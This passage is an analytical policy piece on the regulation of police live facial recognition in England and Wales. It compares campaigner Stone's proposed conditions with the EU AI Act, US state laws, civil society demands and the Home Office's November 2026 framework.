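In a survey by the Mayor's Office for Policing and Crime, 85 per cent of respondents backed using live facial recognition to find serious and violent criminals, people wanted by the courts, and people at risk to themselves, according to the BBC. The Met often describes this result more broadly, saying that 85 per cent of Londoners back the technology "to keep them safe". Someone could support all three uses and still object to scanning a high street for shoplifters.

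The government commissioned a broader survey of 3,920 adults, representative of England and Wales. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) says the survey covered how much people knew about the technology, which uses they found acceptable and what worried them. A sample that size has a margin of error under two percentage points on a simple yes-or-no question. That makes the survey a much better guide to opinion than the government's public consultation, where people chose whether to respond, or Big Brother Watch's petition against the Met's cameras, which gathered fewer than 54,000 signatures in five years.

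Ministers concluded from this research and consultation that the public supports a specific law on police use of biometrics, though people differ on what it should contain. This is awkward for a campaign to end live facial recognition, but it does not refute Stone's argument about suspicion, because if checking people without cause is wrong, majority approval does not make it right.

### Calls to stop, 2019 to 2024

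The Commons Science and Technology Committee made Parliament's first prominent call for a halt in July 2019, when it asked for a moratorium. The evidence on accuracy was far worse for the police then than it is now. According to Big Brother Watch, University of Essex researchers commissioned by the Met found that same month that its live system was highly inaccurate and likely to breach human rights.

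The broadest call came in October 2023, when 65 parliamentarians and 31 campaign groups signed a statement asking police and private companies to "immediately stop" using live facial recognition for public surveillance. Stone says Big Brother Watch coordinated it. She describes the parliamentarians as 65 MPs, but Big Brother Watch's *65 parliamentarians call for “immediate stop” to live facial recognition surveillance* lists 38 MPs and 27 peers. They included the Liberal Democrat leader Sir Ed Davey, the Green MP Caroline Lucas and Davis. The statement had cross-party support, but only four of the MPs were Conservatives, the party then in government.

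The signatories openly disagreed about why the cameras should stop. Some thought live facial recognition was incompatible with human rights or doubted that it was necessary. Others objected that it lacked safeguards, a sufficient legal basis or a democratic mandate. An Act of Parliament could satisfy the second group without satisfying the first. The signatories avoided this problem by not saying what would have to happen before the cameras could return. The Independent's headline, *MPs join campaign group’s call for facial recognition ban*, used a stronger word, "ban", than the signatories had. The Home Office replied that the technology had a sound legal basis, which the courts had confirmed.

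The Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee heard from senior officers in December 2023 and set out its conclusions in a letter in January 2024. Berry later told MPs that this committee had called for primary legislation, whereas the Commons committee had wanted the use of facial recognition to stop.

Some of what members then said in Parliament can be traced to Big Brother Watch. The Green peer Jenny Jones, who had signed the 2023 statement, asked a minister in the Lords whether facial recognition would be one of the areas of AI that the government regulated. She posted the question in October 2024, in *Facial recognition technology is being used a lot by police forces*, above background material that was credited to the group and still contained its phrase "our ongoing legal challenge". The question is in her own words, and in it she asks for regulation, not a halt.

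Ribeiro-Addy borrowed more directly from the group. In the November 2024 debate she said that the Met's own testing had identified "disproportionately higher inaccuracy rates when attempting to identify people of colour and women". The same words appear in the group's 2023 press release, which added that the Met had tried to reduce the problem by adjusting its settings. The passage Computer Weekly quotes from her speech does not include that qualification. She also repeated the 89 per cent figure, which was by then 18 months old. The Commons therefore heard an outdated error rate presented as current, though MPs of all parties use campaigners' briefings and there is nothing improper in doing so.

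### The first Commons debate

The debate took place on 13 November 2024, eight years after the Met first used live facial recognition at the Notting Hill Carnival. Whittingdale had secured it in Westminster Hall, a second Commons debating chamber where MPs discuss a subject without voting on it. Fifteen politicians spoke, according to Big Brother Watch's *MPs debate police use of facial recognition for the first time* (2024), and several cited the group's research.

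Most of the MPs in this debate wanted a law. By Computer Weekly's count, only one, the Liberal Democrat Bobby Dean, explicitly asked for police to stop using the cameras, and only until Parliament had legislated. Davis, Butler and Ribeiro-Addy had all signed the call for an immediate stop a year earlier. In this debate, Davis argued for specific legislation and judicial oversight, and Butler argued for regulation and for looking at the EU's requirement for a judge's approval. They may well have still wanted a halt, but they did not press the minister for one.

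Berry's reasoning was closest to Stone's. She said accuracy was not her main concern and wanted Parliament to debate the technology "from first principles", but she too asked for primary legislation. Whittingdale quoted Big Brother Watch's description of the cameras as "constant generalised surveillance", and Liberty's view that only a ban would be enough. He rejected a ban because he thought the cameras clearly helped police catch people wanted for serious offences, but the lack of clear law troubled him. Philp saw merit in national rules and preferred to let ministers make regulations, which they could update more easily than an Act. He urged the government not to halt the cameras in the meantime.

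The policing minister, Diana Johnson, did not order a halt. She said the technology could transform policing, acknowledged "legitimate concerns" about misidentification and privacy, and promised meetings with regulators and civil society groups before the end of the year. Senior officers had already told the government that they, too, wanted a clearer framework, because the lack of one was holding back their use of the cameras.

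## The call for statutory limits, and the EU and US laws it cites

The people calling for clearer law on facial recognition did not all want the same law. Stone's model, in the interview that IPS published, was the EU's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence that the EU adopted in 2024. She set three conditions for any UK law:

1. A judge must approve the use of facial recognition in advance.
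2. Watchlists may include only people suspected of serious crimes.
3. Nobody may use the technology as evidence in court.

Stone called the EU's AI Act imperfect but said the EU was "miles ahead of the UK". The Act contains looser versions of her first two conditions but no equivalent of the third.

### What the EU Act allows

Article 5 of the AI Act lists banned uses of AI and has applied since February 2025. It forbids police to use "real-time" remote biometric identification, which includes live facial recognition, in public places unless this is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

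- searching for missing people, or for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- finding a suspect in order to investigate, prosecute or punish an offence that is on a list in the Act and carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Even for these purposes, police may use the system only to confirm the identity of a "specifically targeted individual". They must first assess the effect on people's rights and register the system in an EU database, though in an emergency they can register it afterwards. They must also notify regulators of each use.

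A member state must pass its own law, which may be stricter than the Act, before its police can rely on any of these exceptions. Until it does, the ban applies there in full.

### Where Stone's conditions go further

Stone wants a judge to approve each use. Article 5 of the EU AI Act also accepts approval from an independent administrative authority whose decisions are binding, so a country could let a regulator decide. In an emergency, police may start using the system without approval if they request it within 24 hours. If the request is refused, they must stop immediately and delete everything they collected. Stone mentioned no emergency exception, but the interview was short and she may not have got to it.

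Requiring approval for every deployment need not create much paperwork for the police. The Met carried out 24 operations in its six-month Croydon pilot, which would have meant about one application a week. Passing the EU's test would be harder. The judge or authority must be satisfied, on objective evidence or clear indications, that the use is necessary and that its duration, area and the people sought are limited to what is necessary. A force that scans a busy high street for anyone on a long watchlist would struggle to show that.

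Stone would allow fewer kinds of people on watchlists than the Act does, and she is less specific about which crimes count. Read literally, "only those suspected of serious crimes" excludes a kidnapped child, whom Article 5 would let police look for. This is hard to defend, because the cameras intrude on passers-by equally whoever is on the list, and finding a kidnapped child is about as good a reason for the intrusion as there could be. There is a better case for leaving out some missing adults, such as a woman reported missing by the violent partner she is hiding from, but a UK statute could deal with them separately.

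Stone did not define a serious crime. The EU's list includes murder, rape, kidnapping, terrorism, armed robbery and drug trafficking, but not shoplifting or ordinary burglary. The EU law would have ruled out some work the Home Office is proud of, such as checking whether registered sex offenders at the Notting Hill Carnival were keeping to their conditions, which fits none of the law's three permitted purposes. Among the suspects the Home Office singles out from the Croydon pilot, those wanted for rape or kidnap would qualify, but sexual assault as such is not on the list.

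Stone herself added the third condition, that matches be kept out of court. Article 5 does not require this, but it forbids any decision that has an adverse legal effect on a person and rests solely on the system's output, so police could not arrest someone on an alert alone. British forces already tell officers to check matches themselves before acting, and the EU rule would give that practice legal force.

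A ban on using matches as evidence would have little effect on live use by the police. Once officers have stopped a wanted man and confirmed who he is, the prosecution does not need the alert. The ban would matter more for retrospective searches, where the defendant may dispute at trial that he is the person in the CCTV footage. Even with the ban, these defendants would need to know that software had picked them out, because otherwise they could not challenge how the investigation began.

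### Retrospective searches and the delay to 2027

The AI Act does not ban police from searching stored images, but it treats these searches as a high-risk use, with separate rules in Article 26. Police looking for a particular suspect or convicted person must get approval from a judicial or administrative authority, either beforehand or within 48 hours, and each search must relate to a specific offence. They need no approval when they first try to identify a possible suspect from objective facts linked to the crime. That exception covers the most common British use, which is identifying an unknown suspect. Copying the EU's rules would therefore change much less for retrospective searches than for live cameras.

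The EU has postponed the start of those rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Leaseurope, *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*). The postponement covers AI used in law enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It does not affect the ban on live use. The amending law rolled back nothing already in force and added two prohibitions to Article 5, according to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

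### Does the Act ban live use or legalise it?

The European Parliament voted for a complete ban in June 2023 but gave it up in negotiations that December, according to Biometric Update's *Real-time remote biometrics banned in EU*. Patrick Breyer, a German Pirate Party member of that parliament, complained that the Act had become an instruction manual for governments that wanted mass surveillance.

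Breyer had a point, because a government that wants live facial recognition can now copy the permitted purposes into national law and say that the EU approves. But the Act doesn't authorise any police force by itself, and it preserves any stricter ban in other EU law. Adopting Article 5 would severely restrict police in Britain, who already use the technology on shopping streets. It would still allow them to scan people without suspicion, which Stone believes is wrong in itself.

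Hungary is the obvious test of how well the Act works. In 2025 its parliament passed a law letting police use facial recognition to identify people at banned Pride events. Big Brother Watch says this breaches Article 5. That must be right if the police use the system live, because going to a banned march is a petty offence punishable by a fine, far below the four-year threshold. Article 5 does not apply if they compare recorded images afterwards, although the Act counts short delays as "real-time" to stop police from evading the ban.

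Stone mentioned Hungary in her interview too, as an example of authoritarian methods spreading to Britain. She did not mention that Hungary is in the EU, so the ban she admired already applied there. Enforcement has been no more visible elsewhere in the EU. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, written a year after the prohibitions took effect, found responsibility scattered among national authorities and no announced action against anyone for breaking them. EU law goes much further than UK law in what it forbids, but the EU has not yet shown that it can make a government comply.

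### The American comparison

Big Brother Watch has also pointed to the United States. In July 2024 it coordinated a letter from nine groups to Yvette Cooper and Peter Kyle, ministers in the new Labour government. The groups wrote that "multiple states have banned law enforcement from using the technology entirely". Statewatch (2024), one of the nine, published the letter in full. A second letter, to the Scottish government, repeated the claim.

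The footnote to that sentence cites two news stories, one about a Montana law "restricting" police use and the other about San Francisco's ban, but neither supports it. Montana's law, passed in 2023, forbids continuous facial surveillance but lets police search for a face when investigating a serious crime, normally with a warrant. In 2019, San Francisco banned its police from using facial recognition, but it is a city, and its ordinance does not bind other police forces in California.

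Some states had come closer to a full ban, but loosened their restrictions before the groups wrote their letter. Vermont banned police use in 2020 and made an exception for child sexual exploitation cases the next year. In 2021, Virginia barred local police from using the technology without the legislature's approval, then allowed it under rules in 2022. New Orleans also loosened its 2020 city ban, allowing the technology in investigations of violent crime in 2022.

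The letter also made the EU's law sound stricter than it is. It described exceptions for "only the most serious crimes" and prior judicial approval for each deployment. It left out the exception for missing people, the 24-hour rule and the option of approval by a non-judicial authority.

Silkie Carlo, not Stone, signed the letter for Big Brother Watch. In the CIVICUS interview, Stone compared the UK only with the EU. There is no sign that she has made the claim about the US herself, so the group and its co-signatories are responsible for the mistake.

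An accurate account of Montana's law would have served the campaign better. The law bans continuous surveillance and limits searches of stored images to serious crimes, with a warrant. This is close to what Stone wants, and stricter on stored images, since her arguments are mostly about live cameras. Virginia's 2022 law likewise allowed searches but barred police from using the technology to track people in public in real time. American legislators have often treated live surveillance as worse than a search after a crime, and a British Act could do the same.

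### Is the UK an outlier?

The 2024 letter warned that the UK "risks becoming an outlier in the democratic world". By February 2026 Big Brother Watch was making the stronger claim that the UK "stands alone" among liberal democracies in allowing widespread facial recognition "absent controls".

British police are subject to controls, and South Wales Police lost in court for failing to meet them. Britain is also not the only democracy without a dedicated national law, so the stronger version of the claim is wrong on both points. The US Congress has never passed a dedicated law on police facial recognition, and most states have left their forces largely free to search stored images. The group's own submission describes American immigration agents using phone apps to check the status of people going about their daily lives.

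It is much more convincing to claim only that police in England and Wales routinely use live facial recognition on ordinary streets to find wanted people, which EU law forbids and American police have seldom tried. Even this claim does not apply to the whole UK, because Scotland has held back. In June 2026 the Scottish government said it wanted to make sure any police use was lawful before deployments began, according to Computer Weekly's *Scottish minister clarifies police facial-recognition approach* (2026).

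The comparison with other democracies shows that strict limits are normal in a democracy, and that ministers who reject them should explain why Britain needs something different. Being unusual is not by itself an argument against the cameras, because other democracies might be missing out on a good way to catch criminals.

### What campaigners asked for in 2026

On 4 December 2025, the government opened a consultation on a new legal framework. Its questions covered the first two of Stone's conditions. According to techUK's *Home Office launches consultation on legal framework*, ministers asked whether the seriousness of the harm should determine when police may use the technology, and whether some uses should need approval from a senior officer or an independent body.

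In its February 2026 response, Big Brother Watch asked the government to ban live facial recognition explicitly or, failing that, to adopt the EU Act as the minimum. Stone takes the same position, but the group's response is far more detailed. It wanted police to try other ways of finding people before putting them on a watchlist, and to have specific intelligence linking each person to the place where the cameras would go. It also opposed searches for victims and witnesses.

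The group proposed defining serious crime by the "qualifying offences" in British law that already govern how long police may keep DNA and fingerprints, which include sexual and violent crimes, terrorism and burglary. This definition would be much narrower than the Met's, which the group says covers any recordable offence for which an adult could get a year in prison. But it is hard to reconcile with the demand for an EU minimum, because ordinary burglary is not on the EU's list. As a possible remedy, the group suggested requiring that the particular suspect could reasonably expect a sentence of four years or more. That would be stricter than the EU rule, which depends only on the maximum sentence for the offence.

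Liberty also recommended a model inspired by the EU Act, with a short list of lawful purposes and independent authorisation. John Whittingdale had quoted Liberty's preference for a ban in the 2024 debate.

In June 2026 both groups joined ten others to set out the "minimum, necessary protections" for the coming law, as reported in Computer Weekly's *Civil society: Police facial recognition must be strictly limited*. They would let police use live facial recognition to find people reasonably suspected of serious crimes, to respond to threats to life, and to search for missing people and victims of kidnapping or trafficking. Either a judge or an independent authority could give approval. These uses and this approval rule were closer to Article 5 than to Stone's conditions, and Big Brother Watch had dropped its objection of four months earlier to searching for victims.

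They were stricter than the EU Act about where police could use live facial recognition, barring it at protests, schools, places of worship, health centres and polling stations. That ban would address Stone's worry about protest more directly than any of her three conditions, under which a judge could still approve a search for a murder suspect at a march.

Joint statements are compromises, and some signatories may want more than the minimum this one sets out. Still, a minister reading it would reasonably conclude that Britain's main civil liberties groups could accept an Act that permits some live facial recognition.

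### The government's plan

In January 2026, before the consultation ended, ministers announced what they called the largest-ever roll-out of live facial recognition in England and Wales. Big Brother Watch complained that expansion seemed to have been already decided. In May, the government confirmed in the King's Speech, which sets out its legislative programme, that the new rules would be part of a Police Reform Bill.

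The government published its response on 4 November 2026. It had received 1,261 completed online submissions and 588 emails, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026). In the response, the Home Office promises a statutory framework with "specific powers and obligations", so it now agrees with Stone that Parliament should legislate. The table compares her conditions with what the Home Office announced that day.

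| Stone's condition | What the government announced | What the announcement leaves unsaid |
|---|---|---|
| A judge approves use in advance | A watchdog oversees forces and, in extreme cases, can seek a court injunction to stop them using the technology | Who must approve a deployment, and whether that person must be independent of the police |
| Watchlists include only people suspected of serious crimes | Use must be proportionate and "intelligence led", when officers believe wanted people could be in the area | How serious an offence must be, and whether victims or witnesses can be on a watchlist |
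| No use as evidence in court | Nothing | Whether prosecutors can rely on a match |

The watchdog is a gain for campaigners. Big Brother Watch had asked for a single independent body able to seek injunctions, and the government has agreed to create one. The government also promises independent testing for bias by age, gender and race. But Stone wants a judge to decide before the cameras are turned on. An injunction would come only after a force had broken the rules, and would do little for people already scanned unlawfully.

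The "intelligence led" test looks weak. Wanted people *could* be in any busy town centre on any day, so the phrase, on its ordinary meaning, would allow nearly everything the Met does now. The groups' June statement would require police to justify believing that the particular person they are looking for will be there.

Ministers have said little about a seriousness threshold. The policing minister, Sarah Jones, promised "parameters and principles" in law and said she would not expect police to use the cameras to find her over an unpaid parking fine, according to TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws*. Most parking penalties in England are civil debts, not crimes, so her example rules out very little. It leaves open whether police could use the cameras to look for shoplifters, the point on which Stone and the Met disagree.

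According to The Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026), documents from another part of the Home Office already describe plans to use live facial recognition for administrative immigration enforcement, which falls well below any serious-crime threshold. Kaelynn Narita of the3million, which represents EU citizens in the UK, warned that errors in immigration records could lead the system to flag the wrong people. Stone's watchlist condition would forbid this use unless the person was also suspected of a serious crime.

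The new framework will cover other public bodies as well as the police. Big Brother Watch had asked for this so that the law could forbid the other bodies to use facial recognition, but the government intends to give them powers to use it, along with duties.

William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, who oversees police use of both, welcomed the plan on 17 November as "an important step towards primary legislation". But his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) lists seven questions that the government has yet to answer, including what necessity and proportionality will mean in practice, whether the watchdog will have enough money, and which safeguards will be in the Act instead of a code of practice.

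That last question matters most for Stone, who said in 2025 that she did not know whether Labour intended "comprehensive legislation or mere codes of practice". The government now intends both an Act and a statutory code, much as Gikay recommended. If the Act only creates the watchdog and requires use to be proportionate, while the code decides who goes on a watchlist, Stone will have the primary legislation she demanded but not most of what she wanted it to do. When Webster wrote, ministers had not yet laid the Police Reform Bill before Parliament, so nobody outside government could tell which rules would be in the Act and which would be left to the code.
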